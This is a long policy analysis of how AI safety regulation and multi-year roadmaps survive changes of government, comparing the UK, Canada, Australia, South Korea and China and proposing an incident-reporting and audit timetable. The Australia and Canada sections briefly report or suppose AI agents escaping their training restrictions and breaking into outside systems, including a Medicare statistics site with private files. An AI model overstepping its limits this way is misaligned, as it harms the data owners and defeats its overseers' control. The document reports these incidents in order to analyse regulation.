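AISI survived both changes of prime minister with its staff and purpose largely intact. De Zoete was Sunak's adviser on AI before running the institute, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advised Starmer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing leading technical specialists into government on lower salaries than companies pay, and non-profits around the world use its testing tools. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that Sunak deserved credit for creating "a global asset". His government's Budget put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of public services, though AISI will get only part of that.

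A new prime minister had little reason to close the institute. It didn't impose costs on companies, its advice became more valuable as models improved, and it gave Britain something to offer other governments. But it still has no statutory protection. When AISI published the letter, its website described it as part of DSIT, a department that no longer existed.

AISI's access to models has been less secure. In a Lords debate on 16 June 2026, a minister said AISI was one of a handful of organisations to receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. By September the Financial Times was reporting that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. On 12 October the Cabinet Office confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, after work with developers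 and the US government. AISI's access may therefore now depend partly on Washington.

Work on legislation fared much worse. Burnham could continue with Starmer's Cyber Bill because it was already before Parliament, where members could amend it after the DWP attack. But after two years of parliamentary time, he had no frontier AI bill to take over, and the promise to put AISI on a statutory footing remains unfulfilled.

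The manifesto pledge still has some value because, by convention, the House of Lords doesn't block a bill that the governing party promised in its manifesto. Burnham would therefore find it easier to pass this law before the next general election than a successor might afterwards.

### Should Britain wait?

Ministers have cited scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay since Sunak's time, and AISI's letter expresses a great deal of it. This uncertainty justifies holding back detailed technical rules, but not incident reporting or access to models, which would reduce it. In the June debate published by Parallel Parliament, one peer complained that "wait and see" had produced only "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action". Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, adds that Labour's 2024 promise was based largely on hypothetical abilities, whereas by 2026 Anthropic's Mythos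 had found thousands of new security vulnerabilities.

Opponents of regulation also worry about growth. The committee cites OECD estimates that AI could raise Britain's annual productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points over the next decade, and ministers don't want to discourage that growth. The committee replies that people and businesses won't adopt AI they don't trust, and that Britain could export its expertise in checking AI systems. Neither side has shown how much a law confined to a few frontier developers would help or hurt growth. Most British companies would use the models rather than develop them, so the law would probably cost them little directly, unless developers withheld their newest models from Britain.

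A more serious fear is that AISI could lose voluntary access, because developers may share less with an institute that can punish them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* therefore recommends a narrow safety bill and an independent AISI that doesn't regulate. ControlAI instead wants AISI to become the regulator.

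Separating the two jobs seems better, since AISI's relationships with developers would be difficult to rebuild. Companies would still know that a regulator might act on AISI's findings, so separation wouldn't remove the problem. But the report about Anthropic suggests that Britain can lose voluntary access even without passing a law, and ministers currently have no legal remedy when that happens.

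The last argument is that Britain shouldn't act alone when most leading developers are abroad. In 2025 ministers also feared diverging from Washington. Burnham's preference for international principles is a more constructive version of the same argument, and developers would find it harder to avoid a rule that several countries share. However, G20 agreements are political commitments. Even a successful Manchester Compact wouldn't bind a company until national legislatures acted on it, so Britain would still need a bill.

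Waiting for the summit could also delay developers' duties until after the next election. The connected devices law's duties took effect 29 months after the bill was introduced. If ministers introduced a frontier AI bill just after the summit in November 2027 and it took as long, the duties would begin in April 2030, after the last possible date for that election. Burnham acknowledged that the pace of AI might force governments to start on safeguards before the summit. A short bill on access and incident reporting could start that work without disrupting the talks, because it would put into law two things he is already asking other countries to accept.

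## How did AI safety rules fare in Canada, Australia, South Korea and China?

Canada's AI bill lapsed before Parliament passed it. Australia's government dropped a plan for mandatory rules in 2025 and promised a different set a year later. South Korea passed a law during a presidential crisis and kept it under a new president from the other main party. China turned a technical guide on labelling AI content into a compulsory standard in about 18 months.

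### Canada

In September 2023 Canada published a voluntary code for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). Its six principles covered accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight and robustness. Ministers meant the code to be temporary. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) called it a "critical bridge" to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government had introduced in June 2022. More than 30 organisations signed the code, according to the Government of Canada's briefing note for ministers, *Voluntary Code of Conduct for Advanced Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

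The act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems but left the government to define that term later by regulation. It was part of Bill C-27, which would also have replaced Canada's privacy act. Members of Parliament approved C-27 in principle in April 2023 but had not finished work on it by January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued. That ended the session and killed the bill. MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada* explains that a newly elected Parliament would need to introduce a new bill if it wanted such an act.

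Trudeau's Liberal Party, which wrote the act, won the election that April under Mark Carney and could have reintroduced it. Carney's government chose narrower bills instead. It introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026 (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). The bill would require the companies behind AI chatbots to act "responsibly", reduce the risk of harmful content and have procedures for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded a Canadian AI safety group, called the bill an important first step whose effectiveness would depend on the details (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*). A separate bill, C-36, deals with privacy.

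Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, also promised a digital regulator, as Nichols (2026) reported in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*.

Now that the bills are separate, a dispute over privacy no longer has to delay rules for AI. But C-34 deals mainly with what a chatbot tells its users. It doesn't obviously cover an agent that breaks into another company's servers during a test, and the government doesn't appear to have introduced anything that does. Solomon's answer on that kind of risk has been diplomatic. He said Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" in The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). The temporary code is now in its fourth year, and no act has replaced it.

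### Australia

Australia's Labor government published a voluntary standard and a plan for mandatory rules together in September 2024. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) contains ten "guardrails" for any organisation that develops or uses AI. Under the first five, organisations should make someone accountable for AI, manage its risks, protect systems and data, test systems before and after release, and keep humans able to intervene. Under the other five, they should tell people when they are dealing with AI, let them challenge decisions, share information with other companies in the supply chain, keep records that outsiders can check, and consult the people affected.

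The mandatory plan would have applied to high-risk uses and possibly to general-purpose models. Its first nine guardrails closely matched the voluntary ones. The tenth required a conformity assessment, which is a check that the organisation met the other nine. The department left this guardrail out of the voluntary version but suggested ways to prepare for it. Although the voluntary version was not binding, its drafters used "must" throughout, perhaps because they expected it to become law.

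The department's *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) concluded that the existing regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for AI's distinct risks. It reported broad agreement in earlier consultation that voluntary commitments were insufficient. It offered three legal options: adding the guardrails to existing laws sector by sector, passing a framework law with amendments to other acts, or passing a single AI act. It also cited the AI bills planned in Britain and Canada, neither of which became law.

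Labor won the May 2025 election and Anthony Albanese stayed on as prime minister, but Ed Husic, the industry minister behind the plan, lost his post. In August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended against mandatory guardrails because it feared they would discourage innovation. In October the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) condensed the ten voluntary guardrails into six practices and added advice for developers.

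Australia's government set aside its plan for mandatory rules on 2 December 2025. Its new National AI Plan relied on the country's "robust existing legal and regulatory frameworks", according to IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*, although the same government had found those frameworks inadequate fifteen months earlier. A new AI Safety Institute would advise existing regulators, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, but it wouldn't create new duties for companies.

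Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, wrote that the government had given business what it wanted. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, complained that ministers had abandoned two and a half years of consultation "with almost no explanation". The new minister, the commission's advice and pressure from business probably all contributed, but it is hard to say which mattered most without a fuller explanation.

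Albanese changed course again on 15 July 2026, promising mandatory Australian AI Standards, a new Office of AI in his own department, and legislation early in 2027. The specific commitments listed in White & Case's *Australian AI Update* mostly concerned copyright and data centres' use of energy and water.

The AI incidents of 2026 don't explain this reversal, because Albanese spoke six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. That was also two months before his government learned that another OpenAI agent had broken into a website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. That agent had got past its restrictions during training in June and reached a section with private files. OpenAI reported it in September to a general email inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

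The Medicare incident did change what the government planned to put in the law. Ministers commissioned a review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations, as Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported. On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator that could impose heavy penalties, and six duties for frontier AI companies. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists them:

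- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and reduce major risks from models
- report cyber security incidents to the government
- allow independent assessment of models
- publish and maintain a safety and security framework
- adapt as standards and technology change

White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, adds that the review called for mandatory reporting of unauthorised access. If legislators count unauthorised access as an incident, the Australian rule will cover break-ins that harm nobody, which California's law does not cover.

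These duties apply only to frontier developers, so they don't revive the 2024 plan and wouldn't help someone challenge an AI system's decision about a job or a loan. Ministers are dealing with some of the older plan's concerns separately. The Attorney-General's Department lists a digital duty of care, privacy reform, safety at work and consumer law among the government's priorities, each led by a different minister. This is fairly close to the sector-by-sector option in the 2024 paper. Lander & Rogers, an Australian law firm, thinks the main issue for businesses will be how these reforms fit together.

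Australia also has to make foreign developers comply. Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, argues that the regulator will be effective only if companies train frontier models in Australia. The government is consulting on conditions for such training (PM&C's *Getting it right*, 2026). But Arabia considers copyright the main barrier to attracting this training, and ministers have refused to exempt AI training from copyright law. They plan to put the copyright protections and the safety duties in the same legislation.

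### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in late December 2024, soon after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December and the assembly impeached him on 14 December. MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026) attributes the act's passage to an agreement between the ruling and opposition parties. The act's full title covers both the development of AI and the creation of "a foundation for trust", so politicians could support it as industrial policy, safety policy or both.

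After judges removed Yoon from office, Lee Jae-myung of the opposition Democratic Party won the June 2025 election. His party already held a majority in the assembly and had helped pass the act, so he had little reason to undo it. The act took effect on 22 January 2026, as planned.

The act requires providers to be open about their use of generative and high-impact AI, meet safety requirements for frontier models, and manage high-impact systems in sensitive fields. Officials called it the world's first law with safety obligations for frontier AI (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). South Korea may be the first country with such a law, but the EU's duties for the most advanced models began five months earlier, and California's began three weeks earlier.

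Legislators left most of the detail to the Ministry of Science and ICT. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* says the text barely explained how far each duty went or which companies in the supply chain had to comply. The ministry filled these gaps with a presidential decree and guidelines. It took comments on the draft decree from 12 November to 22 December 2025, and the president signed it on 21 January 2026, the day before the act took effect (timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*). The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* judges the 2025 preparations insufficient.

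The EU had much the same problem, but South Korea kept its start date and delayed the penalties instead. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties and promised a grace period for fines of at least a year. Companies therefore had legal duties from January without the immediate risk of a fine for misreading rules they had only just received.

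During the grace period, the ministry is deferring investigations as well as fines in all but exceptional cases, according to the US government's International Trade Administration. Deferring fines is reasonable when the decree is a day old, but deferring investigations is harder to defend because they could have shown which duties companies found unclear before any penalties began.

IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents in which the ministry sought an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The government also renamed the law's oversight body from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee, which the article describes as a shift from oversight towards growth.

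Even after the grace period, the maximum fine will be 30 million won (Park, 2026), which is about $20,000, or a fiftieth of California's maximum. The ministry can also order a company to correct or suspend what it is doing, which would matter far more to a large developer. As of late 2026, the act is in force, but its penalties are largely untested.

### China

China required providers to label some AI-generated media before there was a settled method for doing so. The regulations took effect in January 2023. In August 2023 TC260, the national committee on cyber security standards, published a practice guide on how to label content from generative AI services. The guide was not binding, but it gave companies a common method to try and officials a draft to improve.

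On 14 March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released binding measures on labelling AI-generated content, together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. Both took effect on 1 September. Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI-generated content* describes explicit labels, which users can notice, such as a line of text on an image, and implicit labels, which are hidden in the file's data, where software can read them. Platforms that distribute content must also check for labels and preserve them, according to AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*.

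China's national standards are either mandatory, with the prefix GB, or recommended, with the prefix GB/T. Companies can choose whether to follow a recommended standard, unless a law or contract requires it. A mandatory standard is binding in itself, and Chinese law reserves this status mainly for matters such as health, safety and national security. Because government agencies issue the national standards, they can publish a standard and make it binding at once, without the separate legal step required in Europe and the United States.

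Chinese officials kept issuing voluntary guides after they had a mandatory standard. On 28 August 2025, four days before the standard took effect, TC260 adopted a guide to hidden labels in image files such as JPEGs and PNGs (Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content*). If a file format changes, the committee can revise the guide without amending the standard.

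Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* describes the process as a sign that regulators are learning as they go, and predicts that they will use it again. China issued the mandatory standard only about 18 months after the first guide, whereas Britain took five and a half years to move from its code for connected devices to legal duties.

But labelling is fairly easy to standardise, since an inspector can check for a visible label. It also suits a government that already controls online content closely, and it does little to reduce the most severe risks.

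### Comparing the four cases

| Country | Starting text | Political event | Result | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Voluntary code of 2023 and the AI and Data Act | Prorogation in January 2025, then a new leader from the same party | The bill died | Voluntary code, with a narrower bill on chatbots |
| Australia | Voluntary standard and mandatory plan of 2024 | Same party and prime minister, new industry minister | The government dropped the plan | A new frontier AI law promised for early 2027 |
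| South Korea | AI Basic Act of December 2024 | Impeachment, then a president from the other main party | The act took effect on time | In force, with most fines deferred |
| China | Practice guide of 2023 | No change of party | A mandatory standard in 2025 | In force |

The governing parties in Canada and Australia gave up their own plans, while South Korea's law survived when the presidency passed to the main rival party. These cases are enough to show that a change of party is neither necessary nor sufficient for a plan to fail, but establishing what does decide the outcome takes research on many more policies.

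South Korea's AI rules may have survived a change of government because they had already been passed as an act, whereas Canada had only an unfinished bill and Australia only a consultation paper. But Lee's party had enough seats to repeal the Korean act and didn't want to. The act also had support from both main parties, promoted the AI industry and set very small fines for companies. Any of these factors could explain its survival, and one case isn't enough to tell which mattered. China provides no evidence on this question because the Communist Party has no rival that could replace it.

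Combining AI safety with other subjects has had mixed results. Canada's AI act was tied to a privacy reform in the same bill, and British ministers added copyright to a frontier AI bill that never appeared. South Korea's act also included support for industry, which attracted allies. The additions to Australia's planned law look more like the British and Canadian ones, since technology companies, artists and data centre operators all have reasons to fight over it. Australian ministers could reduce that risk by putting the six frontier duties in a short, separate bill.

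## How can a multi-year roadmap survive a change of government?

A government can make its plan harder to drop by putting the main duties and dates in an act, giving the work to a body with its own legal status, and requiring any later minister who stops the plan to explain why. It can't make the plan permanent, because a new majority in the British Parliament can repeal almost any act, and voters may have elected that majority to do so.

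Most roadmaps for AI safety standards will span an election. Even the first European standard for the AI Act, which covers only company procedures, took nearly three and a half years from request to legal effect.

### Why a plan can fail before anyone cancels it

Companies have to spend money on compliance before a rule starts, so they have to guess whether it will. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer can prepare early for an audit rule for £10 million, or wait until the rule is certain and prepare in a rush for £25 million. If it waits and the rule never starts, it spends nothing. If the rule has probability p of starting, waiting costs an average of £25 million × p, so preparing early saves money only if p is above 40%. A bad opinion poll for the government could lower a company's estimate of p below 40% and stop its preparations without any change in the law.

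If most companies wait to prepare for a rule, the industry won't be ready when the next minister takes office. That gives the minister a defensible reason to postpone the rule, and a postponement would justify the companies' decision to wait.

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) analysed this problem for economic policy. In their two-period version, a government sets policies π₁ and π₂, people respond with decisions x₁ and x₂, and the result for society is S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂). People choose x₁ before they see π₂, so their choice depends on what they expect π₂ to be, and the best plan takes this into account. By the second period x₁ is already fixed, so a government that chooses afresh ignores the effect of π₂ on x₁ and usually picks a different policy from the one planned. People expect this, so they don't act as the plan requires. The planned policy and the new choice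 are the same only if expectations of π₂ don't affect x₁, or if x₁ doesn't affect the result.

One of their examples is a flood plain. Ideally nobody builds there, and a government can try to discourage building by refusing to pay for dams. But if people build anyway, the government will probably protect the houses, and the builders know it. AI developers that put off safety work are in much the same position.

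The Nobel Prize committee's account of Kydland and Prescott's work calls this a problem of time consistency. It affects even a government that never loses an election or changes its goals. A change of government makes it worse, because the new government may never have wanted the rule. Their remedy was to make policy rules slow and difficult to change except in an emergency, for example by having new rules take effect only after two years.

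Governments also lose expertise when a project is paused. AI companies pay more than governments do, so specialists whose public project stops may well join a company and not come back. A later government that revives the project has to recruit and train a new team.

### Designing an agency for your opponents to run

In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), the American political scientist Terry Moe argued that politicians know they will lose power one day and want the agencies they create to keep working as intended when their opponents take over. They therefore write detailed instructions into the founding law or put the agency under an independent board. Opponents who have a say in the law may ask for procedures that slow the agency down, and Moe concluded that American bureaucracy "is not designed to be effective" (quoted in Wikisum's *Moe*).

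This kind of insulation seems to help agencies survive. *Adverse consequences of the politics of agency design for presidential management*, a study that builds on Moe's work, found that American agencies with more protection from the president lasted longer. It treats this as a problem, since presidents inherit agencies they can't easily manage. Insulation from the president doesn't protect an agency from a legislature that controls its funding. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on new technology, by ending its funding in 1995.

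Writing detailed instructions into law would be the most harmful way to protect an AI regulator, because test methods fixed in an act soon go out of date. It would be better for the act to protect the regulator's existence, its access to models and its right to publish, and to leave the methods to its staff.

### How often do policies survive?

In 2010, Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell published the largest study of this question, which followed all 2,059 federal programmes that the United States set up between 1971 and 2003. According to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, they found that programmes were often cut, altered or eliminated, and more often still when control of Congress passed from one party to the other. For example, eliminations jumped in the first year of the Reagan administration.

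Describing the study in an interview with the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said that a programme has a 4–5% chance of changing substantially or ending in each of its first ten years. At a steady rate, about a fifth of programmes would change substantially or end within five years, and more than a third within ten.

Those odds aren't bad for a five-year roadmap, but they may be too favourable, because many federal programmes give money to people who will complain if it stops. A safety duty instead imposes costs that a few companies will notice, while the public it benefits may never learn that it protected them.

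Presidential orders last longer than their reputation suggests. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017), a study of revocations between 1937 and 2013, shows that an order's survival depends on the circumstances in which it was issued and on later political changes. American presidents issued nearly 6,500 orders from 1937 to January 2021, and their successors have left about three-quarters of them in place. The average chance of revocation in the next presidential term is about 11%. It rises by about 4.5 percentage points if the next president comes from the other party, and by about three points if the president who signed the order had a friendly Congress.

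These averages are a poor guide to how long a controversial order will last, however. Many orders survive because nobody cares about them, while President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office. A single Reagan order from 1986 also accounts for nearly a quarter of the revocations in Thrower's original data. It cancelled more than 360 orders, mostly obsolete, and the main results are weaker without it. In a later essay for the law blog Notice & Comment, Thrower adds that researchers still know little about whether the way officials draft an order affects how long it lasts.

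Presidents revoked 30% of ordinary executive orders, but only 21% of those that sold, moved, altered or set aside government property or staff. In 2015, for example, President Obama recalled grenade launchers and some armoured vehicles from local police forces. Trump cancelled that order in 2017, with little effect, because the Pentagon had already scrapped most of the equipment. Similarly, if a roadmap includes a duty to report AI incidents, a new government can end that duty, but it can't erase what people have learned from the reports a regulator has already published.

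Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows major American reforms after Congress passed them. Airline deregulation lasted: Congress abolished the agency that had set fares, and airlines rebuilt their businesses around the new freedom, so hardly anyone wanted to go back. The 1986 tax reform removed many special tax breaks but left the same committees and lobbyists in place, and Congress brought many back over the following years. Patashnik argues that a reform lasts when it changes who has power and gives people a reason to invest in the new arrangement.

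A safety rule could build that kind of support if insurers used incident reports to set prices, or if hospitals relied on the regulator's warnings. Developers that had paid to comply might also object to a repeal that helped rivals who hadn't. But such groups take several years to form, and judging by the American figures, that is when a programme is most at risk.

Britain has a different problem, which is constant change. In *All Change*, a 2017 report for the Institute for Government, Norris and Adam examined further education, regional government and industrial strategy. In further education alone, they counted 28 major laws, 48 secretaries of state and six departments since the early 1980s. Their claim that no organisation in the field had lasted more than a decade is too strong, since their own timeline has the national qualifications agency running from 1997 to 2011, but the overall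 pattern holds.

Norris and Adam chose these fields because change there was especially acute, so their findings don't show how common it is elsewhere. Their most relevant finding is that much of the churn happened within a single government. Ministers abolished and recreated organisations to show progress, and officials moved on before anyone wrote down what they had learned. Norris and Adam estimated that creating a new department costs £15 million in the first year, excluding disruption. Burnham's abolition of the department responsible for AI, two years into a Labour government, fits this pattern. Norris and Adam recommended keeping key officials in post for longer, making departments explain what they had learned from earlier policies, and requiring a written business case for any new public body.

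### The Climate Change Act as a test

The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 is probably the best-known attempt to make a long-term plan outlast the government that wrote it. It uses several mechanisms to do this, and eight prime ministers have now governed under it.

The Act puts the central duty on a minister, who must ensure that the country meets a target for 2050. Ministers must also set a "carbon budget", a limit on total emissions, for each five-year period about twelve years before it starts. They must take advice from the Climate Change Committee, an independent body the Act created, and publish their reasons if they set a different limit from the one it recommends. The committee reports to Parliament on progress every year, and the government must respond.

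Labour introduced the bill, and the Conservatives supported it. Their leader, David Cameron, was trying to change the party's image at the time (Smith School, *Conservative's plan to scrap net zero target*, 2025). Successive Conservative governments kept the Act after 2010, and Theresa May's tightened it in 2019 (Wallace, *Tory leader pledges to scrap UK climate law*, 2025), raising the original target of an 80% cut in emissions to net zero.

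Court rulings are the best evidence that the duties matter. In 2022 and again in 2024, the High Court ruled that a Conservative government's plan for meeting the carbon budgets broke the Act. Ministers had to write a new plan each time. An election followed the 2024 ruling, so a Labour government had to write the replacement for its predecessor's plan.

The Act protected the targets much better than the policies for meeting them. In 2023, Rishi Sunak's government delayed the ban on new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035, and Labour later restored the earlier date. The national target stayed the same, but carmakers had to plan around a sales rule that changed twice. An AI roadmap could easily have the same weakness if its act promised "safe development" by a certain year but left ministers to decide every duty on developers.

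Support for the Act has since broken down. On 2 October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal it. In *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025), the party complained that the Act was "forcing Ministers to adopt policies which are making people poorer" and proposed a strategy that would put cheap energy first. May called the plan a "catastrophic mistake" that ended 17 years of consensus (Cooke, The Independent). Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, replied that the real error would be to keep a "nonsensical" law (Wingate, 2025, *Badenoch defends vow to ditch climate law branded ‘catastrophic mistake’ by May*). Ward's *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* (2025) disputes the factual basis of the attack. Reform UK, which Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) describes as a major force in British politics, also opposes net zero.

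The Conservatives' complaint is partly evidence that the Act works as its designers intended, because a law that never forced ministers to do anything wouldn't be worth repealing.

For now the timetable still operates. On 2 June 2026 the government proposed cutting emissions by 87% from 1990 levels by 2042. The law obliges ministers to set these limits on a strict schedule, according to *The UK government has set a target of an 87% cut*, an Associated Press report in The UK News. MPs approved the limit later that month by a comfortable majority, against Conservative and Reform opposition (Holder, 2026, *'A decisive moment'*). The legal deadline was 30 June, and Starmer left office a few weeks later. Without that deadline, the decision might well have waited for his successor.

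In September the Conservative MP Andrew Bowie had a slot to propose a repeal bill (UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026)). Bills proposed this way rarely become law, but they do get attention. In October the new chancellor, John Healey, announced a "new course on energy" focused on keeping bills low (Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026)). The Act allows such a change as long as the government still meets the carbon budgets.

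The Act's survival until 2025 doesn't show that it could withstand a hostile majority, because both main parties supported it for most of that time. The next election, due by August 2029, may test that. The Act also benefits from having targets that can be measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide. Nobody can yet measure the risk from a frontier model nearly as well, so a court would struggle to decide whether a minister had met a "safety target" for AI. Courts could, however, enforce duties to publish a standard, answer official advice or make a decision by a certain date.

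### Money, scrutiny and promises abroad

An act of this kind still needs staff and a budget to pay them. A three- or four-year budget lets a regulator hire people for more than a few months at a time and can keep it funded past an election. However, a new government can reopen the budget, and the money may go to the wrong things if AI changes quickly. The American testing centre has kept its tasks under two presidents but has little money to carry them out.

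Cross-party scrutiny is easier to arrange. A parliamentary committee with members from several parties can examine the roadmap every year. Some of those members may become ministers after the next election, and they will at least know why the plan exists. But a committee can't make a minister act, and its membership also changes after an election.

International commitments make a roadmap harder to abandon because other countries notice. They also give a new government a reason to continue that is unrelated to its predecessor. But a government that wants to leave an agreement still can, and the United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice under the same president. Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact" would probably be even easier to abandon.

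Each of these arrangements does little alone, but they work better when one exposes a failure in another. For example, an independent committee may report that a minister has missed a legal deadline, and a court may then order the minister to act.

### The case for letting a plan die

Continuity isn't always good. If people vote for a party that promised to drop a rule, they have a reasonable claim to see it dropped. A government that expects to lose an election shouldn't be able to fix its preferences in place for ten years. Some rules will also be wrong. America's workplace regulator spent more than a decade removing bad standards it had adopted in a hurry, and stronger protection against repeal would have made that take longer.

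AI also changes much faster than parliaments do. If the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete alone kept doubling in under five months, the rate in AISI's November letter, it would double at least twelve times in a five-year parliament, growing more than 4,000-fold. Few trends last that long, but nobody could sensibly expect a detailed test written at the start of a parliament to be useful at the end.

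These objections apply much more strongly to technical detail than to basic duties. For example, developers will need to report a break-in however capable their models become. Legislators can therefore protect the duty and make the detail easy to change, and they have a few ways of doing so.

A review clause requires the government to examine a rule by a set date and publish the results. This lets a new government change the rule after looking at evidence, without attacking the whole law. But a review takes staff time, and ministers can publish one and then do nothing. Companies may also stop investing a year before the review in the hope that it will weaken the rule. Announcing early which parts are open to change would reduce that risk.

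An expiry date goes further, since the rule ends unless legislators renew it, and this can force a decision. In 2014 the British Parliament passed a surveillance law in a few days but set it to expire at the end of 2016, and it passed a much fuller replacement a month before that deadline. But a good rule can also lapse by accident. An American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyber threats lapsed on 1 October 2025 during an unrelated budget dispute, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it. An expiry date soon after an election is particularly risky, because busy new ministers can end a rule just by not getting round to renewing it.

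Updating the rules through secondary legislation is faster, but scrutiny is weaker because the British Parliament can normally only accept or reject regulations, not amend them. A government hostile to the rules can also use secondary legislation to weaken them.

The Climate Change Act lets ministers change the 2050 target by secondary legislation, but only after taking the Climate Change Committee's advice and only if there have been significant developments in climate science or in international law or policy. May's government used this power to adopt net zero. An AI act could similarly let ministers change a computing threshold when the evidence about models had changed, and require them to publish the advice they received. A determined minister could probably still find new evidence to justify a change, but a court could examine the decision.

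### A five-year example

In the following illustrative timetable, an imaginary country passes an AI safety act in month 0 and holds an election in month 30. The act covers incident reporting, which is ready to become compulsory, and independent audit against a common standard, which isn't. Each step has a gate (a test it must pass before the work moves on), an owner who is accountable for it, and a fallback if it fails.

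Incident reporting moves quickly because a regulator only has to settle the details.

| Month | Step | Gate | Owner | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Publish guidance on what counts as an incident | Two assessors, working separately, agree on 18 of 20 past cases | Regulator | The act's own definition applies without guidance |
| 12 | The reporting duty starts | Staff can receive reports day and night | Regulator | The national cyber security agency receives them |
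| 24 | First annual report to parliament | The report arrives on the date in the act | Regulator | A cross-party committee questions the regulator's head in public |
| 42 | Review of the definition and thresholds | The minister publishes the testing institute's advice | Minister | The existing rules stay |
| 60 | Parliament votes on renewing the detailed rules | The vote takes place | Minister | The details continue for a year, and the basic duty has no expiry date |

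Audit takes longer, and the early steps are there to find out whether it can work at all.

| Month | Step | Gate | Owner | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Pilot audits at two developers | Two teams with the same evidence reach similar conclusions | Government testing institute | They publish their differences and try a narrower question |
| 24 | Draft standard and a count of qualified auditors | There are enough auditors to examine each large developer every year | Regulator | The regulator prepares a limited audit duty |
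| 36 | Decision on compulsory audits against the standard | The minister publishes a decision with reasons | Minister | The limited duty goes ahead |
| 48 | Audits begin, in full or limited form | Auditors can store company secrets safely | Regulator | Auditors work only on the developers' own premises |
| 60 | Review of the first audits | Audits have found problems that companies' own reports missed | Cross-party committee | Audits stay limited until a further review |

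The limited duty covers only access for a qualified outsider and a full report to the regulator, with no certificate of safety. The act also lets the testing institute require developers to take part in the pilots, so they can't delay the standard by declining to volunteer.

The government that takes office in month 30 inherits a reporting duty that has been in force for 18 months, one annual report and a team that knows how to interpret the submissions. It also gets the results of the pilot audits, a draft standard and a decision it must make within six months. The regulator's first budget runs to month 36, so its money doesn't run out during the campaign, and the new government sets the next budget.

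A minister who supports the plan can adopt the draft standard in month 36 if the earlier gates went well. If a minister has no interest in AI and does nothing, reporting continues and the limited audit duty starts in month 48. This default is the most contestable part of the design because inaction produces a rule, and an opponent could fairly say that the old government has chosen for the new one. But the new minister can stop the limited duty by publishing a decision with reasons, and parliament can repeal the act.

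A hostile government could also leave the law unchanged but let the regulator's staff shrink. The act can't prevent that, but it can require the annual report to include how many people work on incidents and how many incident reports nobody has examined. The opposition, the press and the cross-party committee could then ask about those figures.

The plan is much weaker if the election comes early. In month 10, a new government would inherit some guidance and half-finished pilots but no incident reports, and it could easily postpone everything. Starting the reporting duty in month 6 would help, even if the first reports went to the cyber security agency and some of the definitions needed correcting later.
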